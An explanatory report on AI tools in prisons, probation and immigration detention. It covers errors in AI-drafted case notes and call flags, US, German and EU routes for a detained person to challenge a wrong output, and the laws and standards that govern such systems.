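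Absurd errors are easier to catch than plausible ones. In Heber City, Utah, software drafting a police report wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because a Disney film was playing in the background. Research by the Ada Lovelace Institute on AI notes in British social work describes a more worrying case, where a tool wrongly indicated that someone was having suicidal thoughts. A social worker who hadn't been at the meeting would have had little reason to doubt it.

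Omissions are harder to spot than invented details because an officer checking a draft sees only what is in it. If a woman mentions in passing that her partner has started following her to work and the summary leaves this out, the note will still look complete.

### How a false sentence spreads

Suppose Luis, who is on parole, tells his officer in Spanish, "Ya no vivo con mi hermano. Volvió a consumir." The software correctly translates this as "I no longer live with my brother. He has started using again." It then summarises the meeting in the clipped style of a case note: "No longer lives with brother. Has started using drugs again."

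1. The summary now reads as though Luis has relapsed, although both the transcript and the translation were right.
2. The officer has six more appointments that day. She sees a clear, plausible note and signs it, and it becomes her account of the meeting.
3. A month later, a colleague preparing for a review reads the note and writes that Luis "disclosed a relapse in March".
4. Another member of staff uses that report to fill in a risk assessment and records a current drug problem, which raises his score.
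5. A language model that summarises the whole file for the parole board finds the relapse in the note, the report and the assessment. It may present these as three pieces of evidence, but all of them come from one ambiguous sentence.

By then the operator may have deleted the recording. Correcting the original note wouldn't correct the report or lower the score, because each is a separate document. If Luis denies the relapse, a reader may take the denial as further evidence that he is hiding something.

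Officers made this kind of mistake long before AI. But an officer who writes her own note has to remember what Luis said, and may well remember the brother, while an officer who only checks a finished draft can approve it without remembering much of the conversation. The software can also repeat the same mistake in hundreds of files, for instance if it regularly drops pronouns when it translates from Spanish.

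Linking each sentence of a summary to the matching moment in the recording would make checking much quicker. The operator would then have to keep the recordings, which would further reduce the privacy of people who have already lost most of it. As a compromise, the operator could delete each recording only after the person has seen the summary and had a chance to correct it.

### Release dates

Prisons in England and Wales released 262 people by mistake in the year to March 2025, up from 115 the year before. Staff often work out release dates from paper records and several computer systems. In November 2025 the prisons minister, James Timpson, told the House of Lords that Wandsworth prison in London could use AI for some of this work, such as reading documents and checking whether a prisoner had used other names.

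The errors sometimes begin before a file reaches the prison. In September 2024, an early release scheme in England and Wales freed 37 people who weren't eligible. Courts had recorded their offence, breaking a restraining order, under a law that Parliament had since replaced, so it didn't match the list of excluded offences. Software that relied on the recorded offence would have made the same mistake. A language model that compared the description of the offence with the law might have caught the error.

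In October 2026 the government announced AI for England's early release scheme. Software that works out when someone becomes eligible can show its calculation for staff and prisoners to check. Software that advised on who was fit to leave early would be a kind of risk score and would need the same testing as other risk scores. Even for the eligibility calculation, a language model is best used only to extract the sentence, the offence and the days already served from the paperwork. An ordinary program can then apply the rules and will give the same answer every time.

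Faster and more accurate calculations would also help people kept in prison too long. If a man is entitled to release after a third of a three-year sentence but the prison wrongly applies a rule requiring half, he serves six extra months. The news is much less likely to report that mistake than an accidental release.

### Lessons, therapy and legal research

Prisoners could also use AI to study, and the evidence from outside prison is fairly encouraging. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that Harvard physics students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a good class. However, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that secondary-school students in Turkey who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot later did 17% worse in an exam than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Many prisons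 have waiting lists for classes, so a tutor on a tablet could reach people who now get no teaching, provided it also worked for those who struggle to read.

Therapy chatbots have some evidence behind them too. In a randomised trial of 210 adults by Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025), symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among those who used a chatbot built for therapy. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial doesn't show that the chatbot works as well as a therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed to be in danger. In prison, the people reading the conversations might work for the operator, and a prisoner would then be unwise to discuss drug use or a fight.

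Legal research is probably the service detained people need most, since so few have lawyers. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) found in a randomised trial that AI helped law students do most legal tasks faster and often better, but those students knew enough law to notice a strange answer. Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested legal research tools sold by two large publishers and found false or wrongly sourced claims in 17% to 33% of answers. Current tools are probably more accurate, but a detainee preparing his own case still needs to be able to open each decision the software cites. If the tablet offers only a chatbot, he can't check whether a case exists, and a false citation may go unnoticed until the judge looks it up.

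## How a detained person can challenge a wrong output

Suppose Marcus, a prisoner in a US federal prison, tells his sister on the phone that he is going to "destroy Reyes on Saturday". He is talking about the handball final, which they discussed four minutes earlier. Call-monitoring software flags the sentence as a threat. An officer reads the sentence and the lines on either side of it in the transcript, and that evening staff move Marcus to an isolation cell on suspicion of planning an assault.

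Federal prison rules treat planning an assault the same as committing one, so Marcus could lose good-conduct credit and leave prison later. He ought to be easy to clear. The prison has the full recording, the recreation office has a list of the teams, and Reyes could explain. But Marcus has to ask for all this himself, from isolation, within these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
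| Written reason for isolation | Staff normally give it within 24 hours | It may mention only an investigation |
| Grievance to the warden | 20 days to file, 20 for a reply | He doesn't know about the software |
| Disciplinary hearing | At least 24 hours after notice of the charge | He has no lawyer, and staff can withhold evidence |
| Appeal to the regional office | 20 days to file, 30 for a reply | The reviewer relies on the same file |
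| Appeal to headquarters | 30 days to file, 40 for a reply | The clock starts when the regional office signs its reply, not when he gets it |
| Federal court | Normally after the appeals | Judges defer to prison officials |

Some states allow less time. Michigan has given prisoners five business days to file a grievance after trying to settle the matter informally.

### Finding out about the software

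The charge against Marcus might cite "a monitored telephone call". No general federal rule requires the prison to add that software selected the call or wrote the transcript. Marcus will assume that an officer listened and misunderstood him, so he will argue about what he meant, when a better argument is that nobody heard the rest of the call.

He could request the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency has 20 working days to respond, but often takes much longer. His grievance is due in 20 calendar days, so even an on-time response would arrive about a week after that deadline.

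### The grievance

The Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996 bars prisoners from suing in federal court over prison conditions until they have exhausted the grievance system, which means using every level of it. In *Woodford v. Ngo* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a prisoner who misses a grievance deadline hasn't met this requirement, which usually ends the lawsuit. A prisoner may have only 20 days to take the first step, while someone hurt in a car crash typically has two or three years to sue.

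Under *Ross v. Blake* (2016), a prisoner can go to court without finishing the grievance process if it cannot lead to relief in practice, if an ordinary prisoner couldn't understand its rules, or if staff obstruct him with threats or tricks. *Perttu v. Richards* (2025) gives prisoners the right to a jury trial on whether staff obstructed them, when that dispute overlaps with the substance of the lawsuit. The prisoner in that case said an official had sexually harassed him and then destroyed his grievances about it.

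Undisclosed software also makes it harder to file the right grievance. If Marcus complains in the first week that the accusation is false, and learns months later that a program garbled his call, the prison may argue that he never filed a grievance about the program. He can best guard against this by objecting at the start to "any recording, transcript or computer program" that staff relied on, but few prisoners would think of that. He also has to pursue two processes at once because, in the federal system, complaints about isolation go to the warden and appeals against discipline go to the regional office.

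Requiring exhaustion makes sense because a grievance officer could play the recording and release Marcus the same day, whereas a court would take months. Congress also wanted to reduce the number of weak lawsuits. Margo Schlanger, a law professor who studies prison litigation, found that prisoners' federal civil rights filings fell by 43% between 1995 and 2001, although the incarcerated population grew by 23%. If the law had screened out mainly weak cases, the remaining ones should have succeeded more often, but she found that they didn't. There appears to be no national count of successful grievances.

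### The disciplinary hearing

Under *Wolff v. McDonnell* (1974), a prisoner who could lose good-conduct credit must get written notice of the charge before the hearing and a written statement of the evidence and reasons after it. He can call witnesses and present documents unless this would endanger security. He has no right to a lawyer or to cross-examine anyone. Marcus can ask for a staff representative, who could fetch the team list, but the hearing officer may refuse to let him hear the recording.

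Marcus may not have even these rights if the punishment doesn't lengthen his time in prison. In *Sandin v. Conner* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled that 30 days of isolation was not an unusual enough hardship to require them.

The Constitution requires very little evidence to take away a prisoner's good-time credit. In *Superintendent v. Hill* (1985), a guard found an injured prisoner and saw three others jogging away. Two of them lost 100 days of credit each. The Court upheld this because there was "some evidence" against them, which it defined as anything in the record that could support the finding. Federal prison rules set a higher standard for the hearing officer, who must follow the greater weight of the evidence when it conflicts. But a judge reviewing the decision will normally look only for some evidence.

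This standard fits flags badly because it doesn't depend on how likely the accusation is to be true. In the earlier example of call scanning, only about 4% of the software's flags identified a planned crime. It seems unsettled whether a flag alone could count as "some evidence". Marcus has a harder case because he did say the words, and a court would probably accept the transcript.

In 2019, New York prisons punished more than 1,600 people after drug tests gave false positives, the state's inspector general later found. Staff had checked positive results by rerunning the samples on the same type of machine. A hearing officer who checks the transcript of Marcus's call by rereading it would make a similar mistake.

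### Appeals and the courts

Even if Marcus files each appeal immediately, the prison bureau can take 70 days to answer both, or 120 with the extensions its rules allow. He may have finished his time in isolation by then.

He can then ask a federal court to restore his lost credit, but under *Hill* he will probably lose. Damages are even harder to get, because the Supreme Court has made it almost impossible for federal prisoners to sue individual officers for them over constitutional violations. State prisoners can bring such claims, but if the punishment cost them credit, they generally have to get the punishment overturned first. The 1996 act also caps what the losing side pays a prisoner's lawyer at 150% of the damages, so a lawyer who wins $1,000 for a client can recover less than the cost of a day's work, at most $1,500.

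Between 2000 and 2019, prisoners filed 91% of their federal cases without a lawyer, according to the federal courts. Schlanger's counts suggest that prisoners have some success, including settlements, in only about 10% to 15% of their civil rights cases.

Marcus could challenge the call-scanning policy instead of his own punishment. *Turner v. Safley* (1987) lets a prison restrict constitutional rights if the restriction is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as security. Judges consider whether the prisoner has other ways to exercise the right, how accommodating him would affect the prison, and whether the prison has an easy alternative to the restriction. Call scanning would probably pass, since stopping assaults is a legitimate purpose and prisoners know that staff record their calls.

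Judges defer to prison officials partly because officials know more about prisons. If a judge released Marcus from isolation and the threat was real, Reyes could die. An officer who has worked on the unit for ten years may well know which boasts to take seriously. This reason for deference is much weaker when the judgement came from a company's model and the officer can't explain what triggered the flag.

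### Parole and secret formulas

A person asking for parole has fewer rights than someone facing the loss of it. The Supreme Court held in *Greenholtz* (1979) that the Constitution gives prisoners no right to early release. Where state law creates an expectation of parole, prisoners are owed only a chance to be heard and a statement of reasons. Under *Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011), federal courts can't ask whether the board had enough evidence. *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972) entitles a person on parole to see the evidence and have a hearing before the authorities send him back to prison. He can therefore challenge a faulty ankle-tag alert more fully than a prisoner can challenge a risk score used to deny parole.

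Companies may also keep the formula secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis appealed his six-year prison sentence because a Wisconsin judge had considered his COMPAS score, and the company wouldn't reveal how it weighted his answers. The state's supreme court rejected his appeal because he could check the answers and see the resulting score. It also ruled that a score can't be the deciding factor in a sentence, and it required written warnings to judges about the tool's limits, though these don't help anyone find an error.

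New York's parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez parole after seeing his high COMPAS score, the law professor Rebecca Wexler wrote in 2017. Rodríguez discovered that an evaluator had wrongly answered a question about his prison conduct, and he worked out that the answer mattered by comparing his form with other prisoners'. He couldn't prove how much it mattered because the weights COMPAS gave to each answer were secret. The board released him in 2017.

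There are good security reasons to withhold some information. If prisoners had a list of the words that trigger flags, gangs would avoid them. An intelligence file might reveal an informant's name. But Marcus needs the recording of his own call, not the word list or the file, and he already knows what he said. Knowing what share of the tool's flags prove correct would also help his defence without helping anyone evade the tool.

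A court can protect material that must stay secret by showing it only to the prisoner's lawyer or an expert. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered a company to let the defence inspect the source code of its DNA software under a confidentiality order. If a prisoner has no lawyer, a judge could examine the material alone. This is better than no review, but a judge who has never met the prisoner could miss the innocent meaning of a flagged passage, such as a reference to a handball final.

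### Immigration detention

Immigration detainees generally don't have to exhaust grievances under the 1996 act, because courts don't count them as prisoners. But the government doesn't provide a lawyer for those who can't afford one. Vera Institute of Justice's *Immigration Court Legal Representation Dashboard* shows that 51% of detained people with pending deportation cases in August 2026 had never had a lawyer.

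From 2016 to 2025, immigration judges ordered the removal of 78% of people without a lawyer and 27% of people with one, according to Senator Schiff's office (2026). Part of this gap is probably because lawyers choose stronger cases. A programme in Chicago provides a better test because it represents people who can't afford a lawyer and doesn't select the most promising cases. Vera Institute of Justice's *Universal Legal Representation Program Increases Detained Immigrants’ Chances of Securing Relief* (2026) reports that the programme raised detainees' chances of winning relief from deportation by 366%. The institute campaigns for such programmes, but even a much smaller effect would be important.

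ICE can also move detainees before a lawyer reaches them. In the first year of the current administration, it sent nearly 41,700 people to another state within 24 hours of detaining them, more than twice as many as the year before, according to The Marshall Project's *ICE Detained Them, and Then They Vanished* (2026). ICE denies using transfers as a weapon and says relatives and lawyers can easily find detainees through its online locator. But Mann (2026) reports in *ICE Detains People in Secret. We’re Suing to Make It Public* that this autumn ICE stopped publicly showing where it holds thousands of people with final deportation orders.

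A detainee who believes ICE is holding him unlawfully can file a habeas petition, which asks a federal judge to review the detention. He generally has to file it in the district where ICE is holding him, so a transfer before filing can change which court hears the case. In one Oregon case, The Marshall Project reports, lawyers filed eight minutes before ICE moved their client out of the state, which kept her case there. Judges in Minnesota often decide such petitions within two weeks, while those in Mississippi and Louisiana usually take three months or more, according to *These Judges Take Months to Decide If Immigrants Have Been Unlawfully Detained* (Astudillo, 2026).

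Federal appeals courts also disagree about ICE's no-bond policy. Nine have rejected it, but two have accepted it, including the one that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. On 1 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to settle the question in the case of Ricardo Barbosa da Cunha, a Brazilian who has lived in the United States since 2005, according to Roll Call's *Trump's immigration detention policy to face justices* (2026).

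Winning a habeas petition of this kind usually gets the detainee a bond hearing, but it doesn't correct a wrong risk score or flag. At the hearing, in most of the country, he has to prove that he isn't dangerous. If ICE's file contained a flag like Marcus's, he would have to disprove it, possibly without the recording. Villagran (2026) points out in *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* that the executive branch can fire the immigration judge who hears the case. If the judge grants bond, ICE claims it can block his release by appealing within 24 hours, according to the immigration lawyer Yaffe in *Immigration Agencies Are Openly Defying Federal Courts*. A lawyer suing over ICE's risk assessment tool told The Intercept in 2020 that detainees had no way to dispute their scores within the agency.

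### Whether ICE obeys the courts

Immigrants filed 100,793 habeas cases between January 2025 and 1 December 2026, according to *Tracking Habeas Cases* (Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026). *1,444 Cases* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the government failed to comply with court orders in at least 1,444 immigration cases. That is about 1.4% of the petitions, but the true rate of disobedience is higher. Many petitions are pending or unsuccessful and have produced no order for ICE to violate, and nobody has found every violation. A Justice Department review in New Jersey found 52 violations across 547 cases, or about one for every ten or eleven cases, according to *ICE and immigration judges refuse to comply with habeas orders* (Immigration Policy Tracking Project). A judge there later called the department's list incomplete.

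Some violations were just late paperwork. *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders* (Pompilio and Wittes, 2026) examined an earlier set of 300 cases. In 110 of them, officials failed to release someone on time, and in eight they deported someone despite an order not to. In another 50, they released people on conditions the judge hadn't allowed, sometimes including ankle monitors. The Justice Department has blamed the volume of cases and failed attempts to communicate with ICE, according to Reader Supported News' *How ICE Defies Judges’ Orders to Release Detainees, Step by Step*.

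Pompilio and Wittes found that judges nearly always obtained compliance in the end, usually by threatening penalties. A court order is therefore still worth having, but enforcing it may take a second or third order, and a detainee without a lawyer may not know how to ask for one.

### How Germany differs

In Germany, Marcus could go to court almost at once. A prisoner generally has two weeks from written notice of a decision to ask a special chamber of the regional court to review it, and in most states he doesn't have to file a grievance first. The court can suspend the decision during the review. It must also investigate the facts itself, which is important for someone who can't collect evidence.

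The standard for punishment is also much higher in Germany than in *Hill*. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has held that a prison must establish someone's guilt beyond doubt before disciplining him. The prison could still isolate Marcus as a precaution, but would need concrete signs of danger.

A 2016 EU directive on police and criminal justice data, which Germany has written into its own laws, covers prisons. It gives people a right to see their data, with exceptions for security. If a prison refuses access, a data protection authority can check the data on the prisoner's behalf. The directive also bans seriously harmful decisions made solely by a machine, unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least a right to human intervention. A prison could argue that Marcus's case falls outside the ban because an officer read the transcript.

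The EU's highest court has interpreted similar rules for businesses broadly. In 2023 it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In 2025 it ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how such a system used their data, and that a company claiming trade secrecy must let an authority or court weigh that claim. Neither ruling concerned prisons, so it is unclear how much they would help Marcus.

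German prisoners still lose most of their cases, which courts usually decide from documents without a hearing. Some prisons also ignored rulings against them, and since 2013 courts have been able to fine prisons up to €10,000 for this.

### What would work from a cell

A usable notice would tell Marcus what to dispute. It might read: "Software flagged your call of 3 March at 7:42 p.m. because you said you would 'destroy Reyes on Saturday'. Officer Lane read part of the transcript but has not listened to the call. You can hear the recording tomorrow." He should get it on paper, in a language he reads, within a day of the move. His time to file a grievance should start when he receives the notice, and restart if the prison later discloses another tool.

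Staff should include in their reasons what they checked besides the flag. Marcus can't answer a statement like "The system identified a credible threat." If staff wrote "We found no weapon, and Reyes says he has no quarrel with you," he and anyone reviewing the case could see how weak the evidence is. The prison should also state how often this type of flag has proved correct there, or admit that it doesn't know.

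Access to data would let a detained person hear the whole call, not only the flagged part, and see the transcript in the original language next to any translation. For a risk score, they would see a sheet listing each answer, its points and the cut-off, so that someone like Rodríguez could show how correcting an answer would change the result. If a prisoner proves an error, the prison should correct every record that repeated it, including any sent to the parole board.

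The reviewer should be someone who had no part in the original decision and has the power to end the isolation. She should listen to the call, speak to Marcus and decide within about three days. This is practical if prisons reserve it for cases that lead to an adverse action. In the earlier example, about 181 flags out of 100,000 calls remained after a careful first check. Even if staff wanted to act on all of them, one person spending an hour on each could review them in less than five weeks.

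Some prisoners, such as Calvin Alexander in Louisiana, couldn't read the notice. Someone other than the accusing officer should read it to them, play the recording and write down their answers.

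## Laws and standards for AI in custody

Courts and Congress wrote most of the rules that apply to Marcus's case before prisons had software that could analyze a conversation. Newer rules deal with AI directly. The strictest are European, but their most demanding parts don't apply yet. The main American ones bind only federal agencies, not the state prisons and county jails that hold most American prisoners.

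| Instrument | Whom it binds | Force | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | Law, with fines | Most bans apply; high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| Law Enforcement Directive | Police, prisons and other criminal justice bodies in the EU | Law, through national statutes | Applies |
| CM/Rec(2024)5 | Nobody; it addresses the Council of Europe's 46 governments | Advice | Adopted in October 2024 |
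| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | An order within the executive branch | Main deadline passed in April 2026 |
| California's prison policy | The corrections department's staff | Staff discipline | Applies; last revised in March 2026 |

### What the EU AI Act bans

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its original bans have applied since February 2025. The Act counts carrying out criminal penalties as law enforcement, so its law enforcement rules apply to prisons and probation services.

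One ban covers software that relies solely on profiling or personality assessment to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of their personal data. According to the law firm Wiggin, the European Commission's guidelines give the example of a tool that relies only on age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

The EU AI Act's ban can apply to predictions about people who are serving a sentence, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, but not to software that supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The facts must affect the result, so an agency can't avoid the ban by adding a token one. A reoffending score is almost certainly legal if it draws on convictions and a parole board weighs it against other evidence.

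Older laws, such as privacy law, can still apply to faulty risk scores. The Dutch probation service used a reoffending tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that an investigation found the tool had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, which would be about 11,000 a year. The tool also relied on outdated data and broke privacy law. The justice ministry told the service to fix it or stop using it.

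A separate ban on social scoring could affect immigration custody. It covers scores that judge people over time by their behaviour or characteristics, if the resulting treatment is disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* discuss a refugee camp that uses cameras and motion sensors to estimate which migrants might abscond. The ban could apply there if the other conditions were met. ICE's Hurricane Score would probably pass this test in Europe, because missed check-ins are relevant to how closely to supervise someone, though a version that used data on people's shopping or friendships might not. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI)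 practices* (2025).

The ban on emotion recognition mostly doesn't cover prisons. Eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that it applies to workplaces and educational settings, with exceptions for safety and medical uses. A prison is a workplace for its officers, so the ban should generally stop managers from scanning officers' faces for signs of anger. It doesn't protect a prisoner in his cell, who is much less able to avoid being scanned. It might cover prisoners in a classroom or workshop, but that seems unsettled.

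The Act's ban on live facial recognition by police also does not cover prisons, because it applies only to publicly accessible spaces and the Act's preamble expressly excludes prisons from these. The ban would therefore not stop a European prison from trying the camera headcounts that Oklahoma's former director wanted.

### High-risk systems and the delay to 2027

The Act allows many other uses but classes them as high-risk. Its list includes tools that assess the risk of reoffending, profile people during criminal investigations, or assess the risks posed by migrants. It also includes emotion recognition where the Act doesn't ban it, and software that identifies people remotely by face or voice.

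The maker of a high-risk system will have to test it, document it, use suitable training data and design it so that people can oversee it. A prison that uses one will have to assess its effect on people's rights beforehand and assign trained staff to oversee it. Someone seriously affected by a decision will be able to ask how the system contributed to it. But outside assessors have a role only for biometric systems, so the maker of a parole score will certify its own product.

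These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a model went on sale, so a prison could install a system in 2029 and still have until August 2030 if the model was first sold before 2 December 2027.

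The same regulation weakened a rule on staff training. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who use AI understood it well enough. They now have to support staff learning but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. This is a weak rule for prisons, where an officer's ability to doubt a flag may be the main safeguard. A more useful change lets organisations that use AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A European prison service could use this to run the kind of racial comparison that American researchers publish for PATTERN, but the new provision does not require it to.

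National regulators enforce the Act. Fines for breaking a ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities. Equality bodies and similar watchdogs can obtain a system's documents through the regulator. For a prisoner with no lawyer, a complaint to one of these watchdogs may be more useful than the right to an explanation.

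### Automated decisions under the Law Enforcement Directive

The Law Enforcement Directive is the 2016 data law that Marcus could invoke in Germany. EU countries had until May 2018 to write it into their own laws. It applies whether or not AI is involved, so it already covers tools that the AI Act won't apply to for years.

Article 11, which restricts decisions made solely by a machine, matters most for scores. Where a country's law allows such decisions, the directive's preamble says the person should be able to obtain human intervention, give their side, get an explanation and challenge the result. Article 11 also bans profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or health.

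The word "solely" is a weakness here too, because an officer who approves every recommendation in ten seconds has technically made a decision. The EU court interpreted a similar rule broadly in a case about credit scores, which could help to address this weakness.

A less well-known article requires authorities to keep facts separate from personal assessments as far as possible. Under that rule, the note about Luis should have recorded what he said separately from the conclusion that he had relapsed. Another article allows authorities to use voiceprints to identify people only where strictly necessary, which would be hard to show for a database of everyone who answers a detainee's call.

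The directive generally doesn't cover immigration detention, because such detention is civil. The EU's general data protection law applies instead and has a similar rule on automated decisions. Britain kept a version of the directive after leaving the EU, but a 2025 law relaxed its limits on automated decisions that don't involve sensitive data, as long as the person affected can have a human reconsider the decision.

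### The Council of Europe's advice on prisons and probation

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024) is the only one of these European texts written specifically for AI in prisons and probation. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and Britain belongs to it. The recommendation contains 30 principles:

| Principle | Advice |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Respect dignity, rights and the law, with liability for unlawful harm |
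| 3 | Avoid bias and discrimination |
| 4 | Use AI only if strictly necessary, in the way that least affects rights |
| 5 | Allow public scrutiny and make the system's logic reasonably explainable |
| 6 | Provide human review and an effective way to complain |
| 7 | Use accurate, representative data and validated methods |
| 8–9 | Protect good relations between staff and offenders; teach users the basics of AI |
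| 10–11 | Preserve privacy rights; make public and private bodies show that they comply |
| 12–13 | Keep and collect only the data needed, and use it only for its original purpose |
| 14 | Limit sensitive data, and use biometrics only in controlled environments |
| 15–16 | Keep security uses proportionate, never cause intentional suffering, and consult prison and probation services |
| 17 | Keep electronic monitoring proportionate and under regular human control |
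| 18 | Allow automatic alerts for broken rules, with professionals responsible for the response |
| 19–20 | Address bias in risk assessment, use results only to manage risk, and leave decisions to professionals |
| 21–23 | Don't let AI replace personal contact in rehabilitation, medicine or appointments |
| 24–26 | Use AI fairly in managing staff, who should get reasons and human review |
| 27–29 | Fund research, commission regular independent evaluations and monitor risks |
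| 30 | Review and revise the recommendation regularly |

Several of these principles conflict with practices elsewhere. Training a commercial model on seven years of prison calls is hard to reconcile with principle 13, since prisons recorded the calls for security. Under principle 18, an app could report a missed check-in, but a person would be responsible for deciding whether it matters.

Principle 26 of the recommendation recommends that people turned down for jobs as prison officers should have a right to know the reasons if AI was involved. No principle gives prisoners an equally explicit right to reasons when AI contributes to isolation or a refusal of parole, so they have to rely on the general advice about explainable systems and human review. The recommendation also advises consulting prison and probation services about security tools, but never mentions consulting prisoners. It does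 not cover immigration detention.

The Council of Europe's AI principles do not bind governments, since each is phrased as something they "should" do. But a prison service could make them binding on a vendor by including them in its contract. Judges at the European Court of Human Rights could also cite them, as they often do the Council's older prison rules, which are also only advice.

### The American federal memorandum

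In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It mostly encourages agencies to adopt AI, but it sets conditions for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety.

The memorandum presumes that many uses of AI are high-impact, many of them found in custody. They include risk assessments of individuals, location tracking, detection of violence and biometric identification in law enforcement, along with decisions about parole and supervised release. The list also includes risk assessments for immigration detention and the security of government buildings. Translation is presumed high-impact if it directly informs an agency's decision, and this could apply to some of the conversations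 that ICE's new standards call non-critical.

For a high-impact use, the agency must:

1. test the system before using it, if necessary by feeding it examples when the vendor won't share the code;
2. assess its likely effects, with a check by someone in the agency who didn't help develop it;
3. keep monitoring its performance;
4. train the staff who use it;
5. provide suitable human oversight;
6. give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
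7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were meeting these requirements, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. If the federal prison system followed these steps for its $106 million call-monitoring contract, it would have to run test calls through the software and record the results. That would produce the error rates that LEO Technologies has never published, though the memorandum doesn't require the prison system to publish them either.

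Agencies can avoid the conditions in several ways. An agency can decide in writing that a use on the list isn't high-impact, for instance because a flag only prompts an officer to listen. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. People should be able to opt out of a pilot "when possible", but a detainee who needs the phone can hardly refuse to have his calls analysed. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, but must renew each waiver every year and report it to the budget office. The agency generally has to publish a summary.

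The memorandum's largest weakness is that it gives the public no rights. Marcus could quote it in his grievance, but he couldn't sue the prison for ignoring it. The budget office has to notice the violation and object, and it is also responsible for speeding up the use of AI.

### State laws and California's prison policy

No American state appears to have a comprehensive law on AI in prisons, but some have general rules for government AI that cover some of its uses there. Connecticut passed a law in 2023 that requires state agencies to list their AI systems and check them for unlawful discrimination. Montana's 2025 law requires a human to review AI recommendations that could affect someone's rights. Idaho has a narrower but stronger law from 2019, which opens the workings of pretrial risk scores to public inspection and stops companies from citing trade secrecy to withhold that information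 from defendants. Glenn Rodríguez had no similar protection when he sought parole in New York.

Older eavesdropping laws can be stricter than any of these. In California, it is a felony to record a prisoner's conversation with a lawyer, doctor or religious adviser without everyone's permission.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that uses lawsuits and the threat of lost funding to discourage state AI rules, as Mackler describes. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The order also proposed a federal law that would override state AI rules but leave states free to regulate their own governments' use of AI. State rules for state prisons should therefore be less likely to be overridden than state rules for companies.

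The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* requires the chief information officer to approve every use of generative AI and doesn't allow that power to be delegated. Staff check new tools for bias, invented content and security problems in a test environment. They must also check the facts in the software's output, and may not put confidential data into commercially available tools. Anyone who contests an outcome that generative AI helped to produce must have access to human review.

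These rules are sensible and also cover systems that contractors run for the department. But the official who approves the tools is also responsible for auditing compliance every two years, and managers can ask for exemptions. The policy covers only generative AI, so most of it doesn't apply to a conventional risk score, though state law requires the department to list high-risk automated decision systems of any kind. Much depends on whether anyone checks compliance. In Tasmania, a policy on AI already existed when the parole board relied on invented cases.

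### Two systems under the same rules

A language model that flags prisoners' calls and a parole score that nobody can override would fare very differently under these rules:

| | Call-monitoring model | Binding parole score |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Allowed; high-risk if it profiles callers | High-risk, possibly banned |
| Law Enforcement Directive | Allowed if staff make the decisions | Probably unlawful |
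| CM/Rec(2024)5 | Advises against it unless strictly necessary | Advises against it |
| M-25-21 | Conditions may apply in federal prisons | Doesn't reach state parole boards |
| California's prison policy | Conditions apply if it uses generative AI | Mostly untouched |

The EU's crime-prediction ban doesn't cover the call-monitoring model because the model responds to what someone said, not just to what kind of person he is. Whether it is high-risk depends on its design. Software that transcribes calls and searches for the word "kill" probably isn't high-risk, but a model that combines a man's calls to assess how dangerous he is almost certainly is. Adding voice identification would also put the model on the high-risk list. The directive would allow either version as long as an officer makes a real decision about each flag. Neither the AI Act nor M-25-21 applies to an American county jail,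 where the sheriff can start using the same model immediately.

The AI Act is harder to apply to a binding score. Suppose an EU country copied Louisiana's rule and its TIGER score. The Act's high-risk list includes tools that assess the risk of reoffending from past crimes, so such tools were evidently expected to be legal. But the Act's ban on crime prediction exempts software that supports a human assessment, and Louisiana's rule doesn't include one. A court could find the score either legal or banned.

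Under the directive, a European prisoner in Calvin Alexander's position could make a simpler argument, that a computer's result ended his chance of parole and the law gave him no way to obtain human intervention. The legislature never looked at his case, so it would be a weak reply for the government to say that the legislature made the decision when it chose the cut-off. The country could repair its law by letting the parole board set aside a score, roughly as Louisiana's board could before 2024.

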